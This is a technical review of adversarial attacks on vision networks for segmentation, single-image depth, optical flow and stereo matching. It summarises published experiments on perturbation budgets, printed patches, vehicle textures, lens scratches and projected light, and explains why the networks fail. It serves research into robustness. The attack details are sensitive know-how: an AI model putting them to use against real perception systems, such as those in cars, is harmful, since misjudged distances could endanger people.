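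On street scenes with large budgets, the single-step fast gradient sign method did more damage than an iterative attack. At a budget of 32, it left the network PSPNet with 2.5% of its clean score. But the single-step attack was meant to lower the probability of the correct label, while the iterative attack was meant to produce the label with the lowest predicted probability. The iterative attack's budget allowed every perturbation the single step could make, so it probably did worse because of its aim or a poor search. It also ran for only 10 iterations at a budget of 8 and one at a budget of 0.25.

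Some components seemed to protect the networks. CRF-RNN, which adds a conditional random field to FCN-8s to encourage nearby and similar pixels to take the same label, resisted untargeted attacks better than FCN-8s alone. Arnab and colleagues found that this addition raised the network's average top probability from 95.2% to 99.1%. When a network gives the correct label a probability near 100%, the loss is almost flat and an untargeted attack has little gradient to follow. Targeted attacks do not have this problem, because their loss is large when the network gives a different label a high probability, and they damaged both networks about equally. Smoothing away the noise is a less likely explanation for CRF-RNN's resistance, because stronger smoothing did not help.

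DeepLab v2 gained some protection by processing each image at three resolutions and keeping the most confident label for every pixel. With a perturbation budget of 8, it kept 21.5% of its clean score under the iterative attack, while a version that used only full resolution kept 15.5%. A perturbation computed at half resolution had no effect on the full-resolution version.

Segmentation networks also use context. For example, a grey area is more likely to be road if there are cars on it. An attacker may therefore be able to change a pixel's label by altering pixels far away. Arnab and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this. Adding Dilated-Net's optional module, which collects information from a wider area, improved accuracy on clean images but made the network slightly less robust at most budgets. The module also adds layers and weights, so wider context may not be the cause. Context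 can also hinder attackers. *SegTrans* (2025) gives it as one reason perturbations often transfer poorly between segmentation networks.

Some attacks on classifiers shift, rotate or rearrange parts of the image while computing the gradient, so that the perturbation works on more models. An image of a cat keeps the label "cat" after such a change, but in segmentation the correct label at each position changes. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that several of these attacks perform poorly on segmentation unless they transform the label map in the same way as the image. Even with this correction, the method that is usually strongest against classifiers was not the strongest against segmentation networks.

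### Newer networks and stronger attacks

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *TsallisPGD* that weak early attacks created the mistaken belief that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers. They ran six attacks for 300 iterations each on a PSPNet with ordinary training. On street scenes, a budget of 0.25 brightness steps reduced its mean intersection over union from 68.6% to between 5.0% and 12.9%, a loss of at least 81% of the clean score. In the 2017 tests by Arnab and colleagues, every network lost at least 9% of its clean score at the same budget. Those tests used different trained networks, but the longer attacks probably explain much of the gap.

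8-bit images can't store a change of a quarter of a step, so an attacker could use one only with direct access to the network's input. They can store a full step, and at that budget all six attacks reduced PSPNet to 1.0% or less.

The attack by Matyasko and colleagues multiplies each pixel's usual gradient by p^(1−q), where p is the probability of the correct label, and raises q from −2 to 1 during the attack. At the start the factor is p³, which is 0.73 for a pixel with p = 0.9 but 0.001 for one with p = 0.1, so the attack begins with the pixels that the network classifies most confidently. By the end the factor is 1 for every pixel, which gives ordinary cross-entropy. The attack had the best average rank over 21 combinations of network, data set and budget, although other attacks beat it in some of them.

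The broadest comparison is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 76 trained segmentation models and 61 detectors. The segmentation architectures range from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). The benchmark attacked them with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD for 20 iterations at a budget of 8/255. Almost all failed completely, and CosPGD reduced most scores to nearly zero. This budget is too large to show which ordinary networks are more robust than others.

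The networks kept more of their accuracy under attacks limited by the Euclidean norm, and those that were more accurate on clean images generally did better. But these attacks were probably much smaller. They used 20 steps of size 0.1, which would normally move an image a distance of at most 2, whereas changing every value of a 512 by 512 colour image by 8/255 moves it about 28.

Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022, is also vulnerable, although it at first seemed to be an exception. It did slightly better than the others under PGD, and its design doesn't provide the separate loss for each pixel that SegPGD and CosPGD need. In a further test with a smaller budget of 2/255 but 40 iterations, its mean intersection over union fell to 0.35%, below the 3.8% of SegFormer, which had looked weaker. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* concludes that Mask2Former is merely harder to attack. This also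 weakens the paper's argument that size matters less than design, because that argument cites Mask2Former's higher robustness than the larger InternImage.

Many newer networks have transformer backbones, which use attention to combine information from across the image, instead of convolutional ones, which apply small filters at every position. In segmentation, transformers handled fog, blur and ordinary noise much better than convolutional networks did, but they did not withstand the max-norm attacks. *OmniPatch* (2026) presents a single universal patch that works on segmentation networks with either type of backbone.

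For detectors, the benchmark used PGD and a variant without a random start, again with 20 iterations at 8/255. Detectors with transformer backbones did slightly better than convolutional ones, and a few accurate models with large backbones stood out. Overall, accuracy on clean images predicted robustness poorly. Neither attack was designed for detectors, and the Mask2Former results show how misleading a general attack can be, so the better results may not hold against stronger attacks. Attacks can also cause different errors than poor image quality does. In one example, blur made a detector miss most of the objects, whereas PGD made it detect objects that weren't there.

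Detectors also output box coordinates, which are real numbers, but these experiments provide little evidence of how far an attack can move them. Dense Adversary Generation changes only class scores, and mean average precision applies a cutoff between correct and incorrect positions, which depth maps and motion fields lack. If a box 40 pixels wide shifts sideways by 10 pixels, its overlap with the original is 30/50, or 0.6, and it still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5. If it shifts by 15 pixels, the overlap is 25/55, or about 0.45, and it counts as a miss.

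## Can a small change alter the depth predicted from one image?

Perturbations too small for people to notice can make a depth network underestimate the size of a whole street, change a car's predicted distance from 11 metres to 80, or leave a cyclist out of the depth map. Printed patches, projected light and scratches on a camera lens cause similar errors in physical tests, but people can usually see these changes.

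### Why one image does not determine depth

A photograph records the direction light came from, but not how far it travelled. An object's height in the image depends on both its real height and its distance:

image height = focal length × real height / distance

In a photograph taken with a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.5 metres tall and 20 metres away is 54 pixels tall, and so is a toy car 15 centimetres tall and 2 metres away. If every length in the scene doubled, including the camera's height above the ground, the photograph would not change.

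A network that predicts depth from one image has to use regularities in its training images, such as the usual size of a car. It can also use an object's position in the frame. If a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels is 1.65 metres above a flat road, a point on the road at distance Z metres appears about 720 × 1.65 / Z pixels below the horizon. A car whose wheels touch the road 59 pixels below the horizon is about 20 metres away, and one at 119 pixels is about 10 metres away.

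He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, also list object boundaries, shading, highlights, silhouettes and contact with the ground as depth cues. These cues are usually reliable in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can change them without moving anything in the scene. Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, argue that depth networks are easy to attack because they depend too much on features like colour and vertical position.

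### Rescaling and flipping a street

Wong and colleagues tested how closely an attacker can control the predicted depth. Most of their experiments used Monodepth2, a network trained on pairs of street images, and 200 street scenes. For each image they altered the network's own prediction to make a target depth map, and then searched for a perturbation η that minimised

|f(x + η) − target| / target

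averaged over the pixels. The search took 500 gradient steps within the perturbation budget.

They compared this loss with Dense Adversary Generation, the segmentation attack by Xie and colleagues, which pushes the output away from the original prediction and pulls it towards the target. In segmentation the two aims agree, because class probabilities add up to 1 and lowering one raises the others. Distances have no such constraint. Suppose the network predicts 10 metres and the target is 11. If the attack measures both aims by squared error, it minimises

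(d − 11)² − (d − 10)² = 21 − 2d

where d is the new prediction. This expression keeps falling as d grows, so the attack has no reason to stop at 11 metres. Wong and colleagues found that the segmentation attack overshot in this way and consistently had larger errors than their own.

The attack made whole scenes appear 10% closer or farther with a budget of 0.02, missing the target depths by less than about 0.5%. Without the attack, the prediction would miss the closer target by about 11% and the farther one by about 9%. At a budget of 0.002, half a brightness step, the attack still came within about 3% of the target. With the larger budget, it could also change depth by 45% with an average error below 2%, although the results varied more from image to image.

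People rarely noticed the perturbations. Wong and colleagues showed 40 pairs of images to 28 people, and 20 of the pairs included an image perturbed at the largest budget. On average, participants spotted one of the 20.

Changing the layout of a scene was harder than changing its scale. Mirroring the predicted street from left to right took about twice as much total change to the image as moving it 10% farther away. Rescaling may be easier because the geometry of a single image does not determine the scene's overall scale. The attack could also replace the prediction with that of an unrelated street, adding walls and trees or removing cars, using about as much change as mirroring took.

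The attack could not fully turn the predicted street upside down. Even with the largest perturbation allowed, the result differed from the target by about 15%, and parts of cars and road often stayed at the bottom of the depth map. To find out why, Wong and colleagues gave the network unperturbed photographs turned upside down. The network still predicted short distances at the bottom, where the sky now was, and long distances at the top, where the road and cars were.

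This is good evidence that the network uses vertical position as a cue. It probably learned to do so from its training data, since street photographs nearly always have road at the bottom. Wong and colleagues also attacked a network trained on indoor photographs, which have more varied layouts. For that network, turning the prediction upside down was easier than mirroring it, though they tested only 20 images.

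### Removing a pedestrian

An attacker may want to change the predicted depth of one object without affecting the rest of the scene. Wong and colleagues found this harder than rescaling the whole scene, and the difficulty depended on the kind of object. When they tried to make all objects of one kind appear 10% closer or farther, the error was about 1% for vehicles and vegetation but about 6% for people and traffic signs.

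To remove a pedestrian or cyclist, they deleted the person from the predicted depth map and filled the gap by interpolating between the depths around its edge. The perturbation that produced this target made the person disappear and left a clear road. It was strongest on the person but extended into the surroundings, so Wong and colleagues tested each part separately:

- When they allowed changes only on the person's own pixels, some people disappeared completely, but others lost only their outer parts.
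- When they allowed changes only outside those pixels, parts of the person still disappeared.

The predicted distance of an object therefore depends partly on its surroundings, and an attacker can exploit this without changing the object's own pixels. Other perturbations moved objects within the depth map. One shifted a cyclist sideways into the path of the car carrying the camera, and others lifted vehicles by about 42% of the image, so that they seemed to fly.

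### Adding and scaling perturbations

Wong and colleagues also took a perturbation that mirrored the predicted scene and added it to the image at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its full strength. As the strength increased, the prediction changed gradually from the original scene to its mirror image.

In another example, they added two perturbations for the same image, one that moved the predicted scene 10% closer and one that moved it 10% farther away. The sum was much smaller than either perturbation and left the image nearly unchanged, so the prediction returned almost to the original. The more informative result is that two separate searches found nearly opposite patterns. A linear function would behave this way, since reversing the input change would reverse the output change. These examples are illustrations on individual images, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

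### Attacks on more than one network

The perturbations generally failed on networks other than the one they were computed for. Wong and colleagues tested them on Monodepth2, its predecessor Monodepth, and PackNet, which has a different architecture and training loss. Between Monodepth and Monodepth2, which are similar, the perturbations transferred less well as their maximum allowed size increased, possibly because larger perturbations fit the details of one network more closely.

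An attacker who knows both networks can avoid this problem. A perturbation optimised on Monodepth and Monodepth2 together worked as well on each as one computed for that network alone. Adding the two networks' separate perturbations also worked at the smallest budget but was less effective at larger ones.

Wong and colleagues concluded that the attacks could not cause harm outside research. Each perturbation took about 12 seconds to compute, too long for a moving car, and an attacker without access to the network could not rely on perturbations made for another one. Blurring the perturbed image weakened the attack but did not stop it. With the largest perturbation allowed, the prediction was still only about 3% from a target 10% closer or farther. Training on perturbed images also gave only partial protection.

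### Errors of tens of metres

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, allowed changes of up to 16 brightness steps, about three times the largest change allowed in the tests by Wong and colleagues. They attacked four depth networks with different backbones on street scenes. In one attack, they tried to maximise the error over the whole image. In another, they tried to make the networks predict that cars, pedestrians and riders were 100 metres away, without changing the predicted depth of the rest of the scene. The table shows the strongest result for each network, in metres.

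| Backbone | Root mean squared error, clean | Root mean squared error, attacked | Average distance of target objects, clean | Average distance of target objects, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.2 | 35.1 | 20.8 | 72.4 |
| VGG-16 | 4.4 | 37.4 | 20.6 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 42.3 | 20.8 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.7 | 25.3 | 21.3 | 56.7 |

The attack could make an object about 20 metres away appear almost 80 metres away. In one photograph, it changed a car's predicted distance from 11.4 metres to values between 4.4 and 80.8 metres, while barely changing the prediction for a nearby pole. The single-step method was much weaker and changed the predicted distances of the target objects only to between 23 and 31 metres.

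ResNet-50 was the most accurate of the four networks on clean images and the most vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues say this supports an earlier claim that more accurate models are less robust. But the networks' errors on clean images differ by only about half a metre, and four networks are too few to establish a trend.

Transfer was weak here too. Perturbations computed for ResNet-50 moved the target objects' predicted depth to only about 24 or 25 metres on the other networks. A perturbation computed for ResNet-18 transferred best, moving the predicted depth to about 36 metres on ResNet-50.

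Zhang and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, which raised the error of three depth networks from just over 4 metres to between 7.2 and 7.5. Attacking a segmentation network at the same time raised the error further, to between 8.6 and 9.8 metres. They suggest that the segmentation network supplies extra information about the scene. With one of the three search methods, however, the joint attack was weaker than the attack on depth alone. Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) use a single perturbation to disrupt object detection and shift predicted depth in a chosen direction.

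Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, computed universal perturbations by attacking a network's internal features instead of its output. They tested six networks that had learned depth from video or stereo pairs without measured distances. The error rose by 25% to 101% at a perturbation strength of 0.05, and by at most 3% at 0.01. Perturbations computed for one network and used on another raised the error by 2% to 18%.

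### Pixels that the network does not need

Hu and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, asked which parts of an image an attack acts through. Using indoor photographs, they trained a second network to predict a saliency map, a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible while still letting the depth network estimate depth accurately from the masked image.

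They computed perturbations against the depth network alone and then masked the perturbed images. The table shows the root mean squared error for a single-step attack with a budget of 0.1.

| Image given to the depth network | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.56 m | 1.14 m |
| Image masked with a saliency map from the clean photograph | 0.68 m | 0.71 m |
| Image masked with a saliency map from the perturbed photograph | 0.68 m | 0.94 m |

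The mask from the clean photograph removed almost all of the attack's effect. A stronger attack with 10 iterations raised the error on whole images to 1.79 metres, and the same kind of mask reduced it to 0.71 metres. The masked images still contained the perturbation on the pixels the network needed, so the perturbation there did little harm. Hu and Okatani conclude that the attacks work mostly through pixels the network does not need.

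A real defender has no clean photograph and must predict the mask from the perturbed image. The last row of the table gives the result for such a mask. The attack also disrupts the saliency predictor, although it was not computed for that network. Training the saliency predictor on perturbed images largely solved this problem, but only against attackers who did not know about the mask. When Hu and Okatani attacked the ordinary saliency predictor and the depth network together, the error rose to 1.11 metres, almost as high as without a mask.

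The needed pixels withstood a perturbation computed for the whole image, but because the attack was joint, the experiment does not show whether they would withstand one computed for them alone. It also does not separate damage to those pixels from damage to the mask. The perturbations looked random and covered the whole image, because a max-norm budget does not limit how many pixels change.

These results make it harder to infer which cues a network uses from the position of a perturbation. Wong and colleagues found that perturbations designed to rescale the predicted scene lay mostly along object boundaries and on the road, and concluded that the network relies heavily on edges to estimate scale. But if an attack can cause most of the error by changing pixels that the network doesn't need, a strong perturbation in one place doesn't prove that the network normally uses the information there.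 The upside-down photographs are better evidence because they change the proposed cue directly.

### Printed patches and painted cars

An attacker can compute a patch in advance and print it, without access to the camera's images. A person who saw the patch would still judge its distance correctly.

Yamanaka and colleagues made patches meant to appear 3 or 150 metres away to a depth network, wherever they were placed. They tested the patches on two networks, one by Guo and colleagues and one by Lee and colleagues, both digitally and as printed patterns in real scenes. The patches worked well on the Guo network, even when tilted by 15 degrees. A patch optimised on both networks could affect both, though it affected the Lee network less.

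The failures again suggest that a patch's effect depends on its vertical position. On the network by Lee and colleagues, a patch meant to look 150 metres away had almost no effect near the bottom of the image, where that network tends to predict short distances. Near the top, the predicted distance was closer to 150 metres.

Yamanaka and colleagues also examined which image regions contributed to the predicted depth at the patch's position. These regions extended well into the surroundings without a patch, but shrank mostly to the patch itself when one was present. The patch thus seems to work by overriding the context that would otherwise indicate the correct distance.

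A small patch can also raise the average error of a whole depth map. In tests by Mathew and colleagues, patches covering about 0.5% of the image raised the six networks' error by 8% to 23%, and patches covering about 2% raised it by 26% to 54%.

Later attacks cover more of the object or look less suspicious. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), Zheng, Lin and colleagues replaced flat patches with textures that cover a whole vehicle, because a flat patch affects a small area and fails from some viewpoints. They designed the textures to work on different vehicles and in rain and fog. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (2025) uses an image generator to create natural-looking objects that shift the predicted depth, and reports success in digital and physical tests.

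According to He and colleagues, earlier experiments with printed patches on vehicles produced average errors above 6 metres, and full textures produced errors above 10 metres. They also describe a patch by Liu and colleagues that looks like a road marking and changes a vehicle's predicted depth without being placed on the vehicle. That attack exploits how heavily the networks rely on the road surface, which fits the geometry of a car's position on a flat road.

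### Light and scratched lenses

Kusakabe and colleagues changed the appearance of objects without touching them by projecting patterns of light onto them in a one-twelfth scale model room. They needed only the network's depth output, not its gradients, and judged each pattern by photographing it in the scene. A pattern that made half of a locker vanish in a simulation had a much weaker effect when projected in the model room, so digital results can overstate a physical threat. The patterns were also clearly visible, which the researchers acknowledge as a drawback.

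He and colleagues instead changed the camera. A small scratch on the lens or its cover has little effect in ordinary light but turns headlights or bright reflections into streaks. The streaks can change the image near a vehicle and disturb cues such as its outline. A person who noticed one would probably take it for glare from a worn or dirty lens.

In digital tests on street scenes, optimised scratches made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Both extremes occurred at night, on different networks. Random scratches shifted the average distance by at most 8%, so ordinary damage does not explain the full effect. The optimised scratches also worked on vehicles and scenes not used to design them, keeping 24% to 92% of their original effect.

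He and colleagues then filmed an approaching car with two cameras, one of which had a scratched cover. The effect was strongest at medium distances. In one daytime recording, the network predicted that the car was about 26 metres away using the scratched camera's image and about 20 metres away using the clean camera's. At night, with the car's lights off, the average difference between its predictions for the two cameras was only 0.1%, which indicates that the error came from the light streaks and not from the cover alone.

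Networks that detect vehicles and estimate their distance from one image were less affected, with average shifts of at most 8.5% in the digital tests. He and colleagues think that what these networks have learned about typical vehicle sizes reduces the influence of a local streak. If so, a stronger assumption about the scene can sometimes make a network harder to fool rather than easier.

### Newer depth networks

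Larger and more varied training sets have not removed the problem. Kusakabe and colleagues repeated their light attack on the small version of Depth Anything V2, a depth network from 2024. The network correctly placed a locker in front of a wall before the attack, but under attack it predicted the wall's depth for most of the locker, except at the edges. On average, the attack left 31% of the original depth difference between the locker and the wall. The test used a single object in a model room, so it shows that the network can fail but not how often.

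Most of the evidence on invisible perturbations comes from related networks. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that perturbations of up to 8/255 cause much larger errors in depth networks built on DINOv2, the backbone that Depth Anything V2 also uses.

Newer networks can also fail without a computed attack. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) tested six of them, including Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro and Marigold, on images with optical illusions or little surrounding context. All six predicted raised or sunken shapes on flat surfaces. The paper attributes such errors to the ambiguity of depth in a single image, because a network has to fill in the missing information from what it has learned and the illusion supplies misleading cues.

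The illusions fooled all six networks, but most invisible perturbations worked well only on the network they were computed for. Depth networks therefore probably share cues that a misleading picture can exploit, and each also responds to faint patterns that have little effect on the others.

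## Are networks that match several images vulnerable in the same way?

Networks that compare several images of a scene are also vulnerable to small perturbations of the whole image. By changing pixels by about five brightness steps, an attacker can make a stereo network wrong at almost every pixel, or push an optical flow network's output towards a motion of the attacker's choice. Patches are much less effective. They cause large errors far from the patch mainly in one early optical flow network, because of a design fault that later networks lack.

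### Two images can determine distance

Unlike a single photograph, two photographs taken from known positions usually determine how far away each point is. For cameras mounted side by side,

distance = focal length × camera separation / disparity

where disparity is the sideways shift of a point between the two images. With a focal length of 720 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car that shifts by 18 pixels is 20 metres away, and one that shifts by 36 pixels is 10 metres away.

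The hard part of matching images is finding the same point in each image. Optical flow networks must do this for two video frames, between which a point can move in any direction. Multi-view reconstruction networks must do it for photographs taken from several positions, which they combine into a three-dimensional model.

In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) argue that stereo matching doesn't strictly require learning. If a surface has a distinctive texture, looks the same from both viewpoints and is visible to both cameras, its distance can be computed from geometry alone. A network needs its training only where these conditions fail, for example on a blank wall. They therefore found it surprising that a perturbation could change the output on textured surfaces, where the network would have to ignore the evidence in the images.

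### Correlation layers and the aperture problem

Many matching networks contain a correlation layer. Earlier layers turn each image into features, a short list of numbers for every position. The correlation layer multiplies the features at a position in the first image by those at each candidate position in the second, number by number, and adds up the products. A high sum indicates a likely match.

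Suppose a point in the first frame has the features (2, 1), and three candidate points in the second frame have (2, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Their scores are 5, 1 and −1, so the first candidate is the best match. But on a pattern of stripes that repeats every 8 pixels, the positions 8 and 16 pixels further along also score 5.

This is a form of the aperture problem. A person who watches stripes through a small hole can't tell whether they have moved by 0, 8 or 16 pixels, and can't detect movement along the stripes at all. If the hole is large enough to show where the stripes end, the person can tell how they moved. In a network, the receptive field corresponds to the hole.

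### Patches against optical flow

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) made the first attacks on optical flow networks in *Attacking Optical Flow*. They pasted a circular patch at the same place in both frames, as if it were stuck to the windscreen, so the correct motion on the patch was zero. They optimised the patch on about 32,000 unlabelled street images to reverse the direction of the predicted motion, and varied the patch's position, size and angle so that it would work anywhere in the image.

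The results differed greatly between networks. A patch covering 0.1% of the image raised the average end-point error of FlowNetC, an early flow network, from 14.6 to 29.1 pixels, and one covering about 0.5% could disturb the estimated motion in half of the image. The largest patch, covering 4.8%, raised FlowNetC's error to 95.3 pixels. It raised PWC-Net's error only from 11.0 to 12.5 pixels, and SpyNet's from 20.3 to 21.0.

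Ranjan and colleagues also printed a patch and filmed it. It disrupted FlowNetC whether or not the camera moved, but the effect disappeared when a person stepped in front of the patch.

The patch changed the error of two older methods that don't use neural networks by at most 3%. But the researchers had optimised it on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, so the test doesn't show how well the older methods would resist a patch designed for them.

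Ranjan and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to the encoder-decoder design of FlowNetC and FlowNet2, which shrinks the image to a small grid of features and then expands it. PWC-Net and SpyNet instead estimate motion on a coarse version of the image and refine it on finer ones.

### A fault in the correlation layer

Part of this contrast arose because Ranjan and colleagues gave FlowNetC and FlowNet2 the wrong input. Both networks are designed for brightness values from 0 to 1 with the average colour subtracted, but they were given values from −1 to 1. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox corrected the input and repeated the attack with a patch 102 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, placed at the most damaging position in each image. The correction reduced FlowNet2's error under attack from 27.6 pixels to 12.4, not much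 above its clean error of 10.1, but FlowNetC remained vulnerable.

The encoder-decoder explanation also has a counterexample in FlowNetS, which uses that design but has no correlation layer. The patch raised its error only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels.

To find the fault in FlowNetC, Schrodi and colleagues ran the network twice, once with the adversarial patch and once with a harmless patch of random noise in the same place. They then replaced the features from one part of the network in the adversarial run with those from the harmless run. Without any replacement, the error was 25.95 pixels.

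- Replacing the features that enter the correlation layer reduced it to 11.31.
- Replacing the output of the correlation layer reduced it to 12.67.
- Replacing the features that bypass the correlation layer left it at 28.36.

The damage therefore passes through the correlation layer. The optimised patches contained many repeated shapes, which suggested that they worked by creating false matches. To test this, Schrodi and colleagues drew a patch of thin black and white stripes by hand, without optimising it for any network. The table gives end-point errors in pixels for patches 102 pixels wide.

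| Network | No patch | Optimised patch, worst position | Striped patch, worst position | Striped patch, median position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.50 | 52.66 | 46.12 | 23.41 |
| FlowNetS | 14.33 | 17.35 | 20.10 | 14.64 |
| FlowNet2 | 10.07 | 12.40 | 21.63 | 12.08 |
| SpyNet | 24.26 | 27.47 | 27.46 | 23.28 |
| PWC-Net | 12.55 | 18.08 | 16.87 | 12.02 |
| RAFT | 5.86 | 8.48 | 8.69 | 5.49 |

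The stripes raised FlowNetC's error nearly as much as the optimised patch did. They were less effective when thicker, lower in contrast or diagonal. For some networks, the error at the median patch position is lower than without a patch, probably because the patch covers moving parts of the scene with a surface whose correct motion is zero.

The stripes also raised FlowNet2's error more than the patch optimised for it did. The optimisation had therefore not found the worst patch for that network, and the low errors in the optimised column may make FlowNet2 look more robust than it is.

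### Enlarging the receptive field

RAFT and PWC-Net also have correlation layers, but their receptive fields before that layer are 106 and 631 pixels wide, compared with 31 for FlowNetC. A 31-pixel window fits entirely inside a circular patch 102 pixels wide at more than a third of the positions on it, and the features there are computed only from stripes. A 106-pixel window is wider than that patch, so it always includes some of the surroundings. Even with a patch 153 pixels wide, it fits inside only at a few positions near the centre.

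Schrodi and colleagues added layers to FlowNetC to widen its receptive field to 103 pixels. The worst-case error under the striped patch fell from 46.1 to 13.1 pixels, compared with 9.95 without a patch. They had also adopted RAFT's better training procedure, but the wider field seems to explain the improvement, because the damage generally shrank as the field grew across a series of variants with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels.

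Another version of the network supports this. Schrodi and colleagues spaced out the inputs to each filter, which widens the receptive field without adding layers. In the widest version, the error was 23.4 pixels with the optimised patch and 23.3 with a patch of random noise, so optimising the patch no longer gave the attacker much advantage. However, this version was much less accurate even without a patch, when its error was 18.8 pixels.

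They also tried to make RAFT vulnerable by giving it FlowNetC's early layers and removing the separate layers that extract context from the first frame. The worst-case error under the striped patch rose from 8.7 to 19.1 pixels. Either change alone raised it only to about 10, so the small receptive field of FlowNetC's early layers was not enough to make RAFT fail. The altered network's median error was still only 7.0 pixels, so the patch worked only in positions unfavourable to the network. RAFT repeatedly refines its estimate after the correlation layer, which may correct many of the false matches.

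Later tests are consistent with this account. In *Detection Defenses*, RAFT and two newer networks, GMA and FlowFormer, correctly predicted zero motion on an adversarial patch and were hardly affected elsewhere, while FlowNetC's prediction deteriorated across the whole image.

### Perturbing the whole image

A larger receptive field helps against a patch because it takes in unaltered surroundings, but a perturbation of the whole image leaves no surroundings unaltered. Schrodi and colleagues used such perturbations, with a budget of 0.02, to push RAFT, PWC-Net and their improved FlowNetC towards motion fields they had chosen. Targets included the motion from a different street scene and a motion field in the shape of the number 42. On ten pairs of street images, the predictions were closer to the attacker's target than to the true motion.

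The improved FlowNetC resisted striped and optimised patches but still failed when an attack could change every pixel slightly. The aperture problem therefore explains why the original network was vulnerable to patches, but not why these small changes across the whole image also work.

Schmalfuss and colleagues tested five flow networks with perturbations that changed colour values by an average of 0.5% of their range. They designed the perturbations to make the networks predict no motion anywhere. On street scenes, RAFT's average predicted motion fell from about 32 pixels to 3.5. An average change of 5% erased almost all predicted motion.

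Schmalfuss and colleagues then compared robustness with accuracy. The most accurate networks, RAFT and GMA, counted as the least robust because their predictions changed the most. SpyNet was the least accurate, and its predictions changed the least. They interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

The measure probably exaggerates the difference. If an attack erases all motion from the prediction, the prediction changes by exactly the amount of motion the network originally predicted. A network that underestimates fast motion therefore looks more robust, and SpyNet seems to do this. In a related test with weak universal perturbations, its average predicted motion was still 14.6 pixels, compared with 28.9 for RAFT, which suggests that SpyNet had predicted much shorter motions from the start. When Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised a perturbation for each pair of frames,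 the remaining predicted motion was similar, at 4.5 pixels for SpyNet and 3.8 for RAFT.

The ranking of networks by robustness also depends on the attack. RAFT had the lowest errors under patch attacks, but its predictions and GMA's changed the most when the attack could alter the whole image. Resistance to patches is therefore poor evidence of resistance to other attacks.

### Stereo networks

Wong and colleagues attacked three stereo networks on street scenes. AANet has a correlation layer, and DeepPruner searches for similar features in the two images. PSMNet stacks the features of both images and compares them with learned filters, without an explicit matching step. The table gives the percentage of pixels counted as wrong, meaning that their disparity was off by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value.

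| Network | No attack | One step, budget 0.002 | One step, budget 0.02 | 40 steps, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.3 | 4.2 | 42.1 | about 87 |
| DeepPruner | 1.2 | 5.9 | 59.9 | 100 |
| PSMNet | 3.3 | 38.1 | 97.3 | 100 |

Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect. The attacker doesn't need to change both images. An appendix to *Stereopagnosia* reports that a single gradient step on the left image alone made PSMNet's output wrong at 97% of pixels.

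The location of the errors partly supports the expectation that texture protects a network. The smallest perturbations mostly damaged regions with little texture, such as sky and foliage, where the images give little information about distance. Larger perturbations also changed the disparity of textured surfaces. Cars and people often kept their shapes in the disparity map, but at the wrong distance. White areas needed especially little change, and Wong and colleagues left the explanation to later work.

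Explicit matching seems to help here, although it made FlowNetC vulnerable. DeepPruner's design is close to PSMNet's apart from the matching step, but it had far fewer wrong pixels after a single gradient step. Both results make sense if matching depends on whether the true match stands out. A repeated pattern creates several equally good matches, and a correlation layer with a small receptive field can't tell them apart. A faint perturbation on a textured surface has to make the true match score lower than a false one, which is harder, though the 40-step attack shows that it is possible.

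### One perturbation for every image pair

All the stereo attacks above used a separate perturbation for each pair of images. For optical flow, Schrodi and colleagues also computed universal perturbations and found that these caused no severe loss of accuracy at small budgets. The exceptions were mainly scenes with dark, uniform areas or fast camera motion. The researchers concluded that well-designed flow networks are safe as long as the attacker cannot access the images.

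Berger, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets*, found that adding a repeated pattern to each image can cause large errors in stereo networks. They optimised one 64×64-pixel tile for the left image and another for the right, and repeated each across its image. With a perturbation budget of 0.02, the share of wrong pixels rose from 1.5% to 48% for AANet, from 1.3% to 53% for DeepPruner and from 4.3% to 88% for PSMNet. A budget of 0.005 raised it to between 8% and 29%, and a budget of 0.002 had a negligible effect.

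The two groups' different error measures don't fully explain the contrast in their results. A small shift can push many pixels past the 3-pixel threshold while barely changing the average error. But Berger and colleagues also measured the average error on synthetic scenes, and it rose from about 1.3 pixels to between 9 and 19.

The tiles mostly affected surfaces that are hard to match. With the tiles added, 73% of sky pixels and 59% of vegetation pixels were wrong, compared with 17% for cars and 14% for trucks. On a blank surface, the perturbation can supply the only texture. Since the attacker chooses the left and right patterns separately, that texture can indicate a false disparity.

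The predicted disparities fit the idea that the two tiles create false matches between the images. Most disparities in the clean scenes were near 2 pixels, but under attack they clustered near 50, so the scene appeared much closer. PSMNet's predictions also had a second peak near 110 pixels. The tiles repeat every 64 pixels, so a false match at 50 pixels would create another at 114. This evidence is indirect, since other processes could produce the same peaks.

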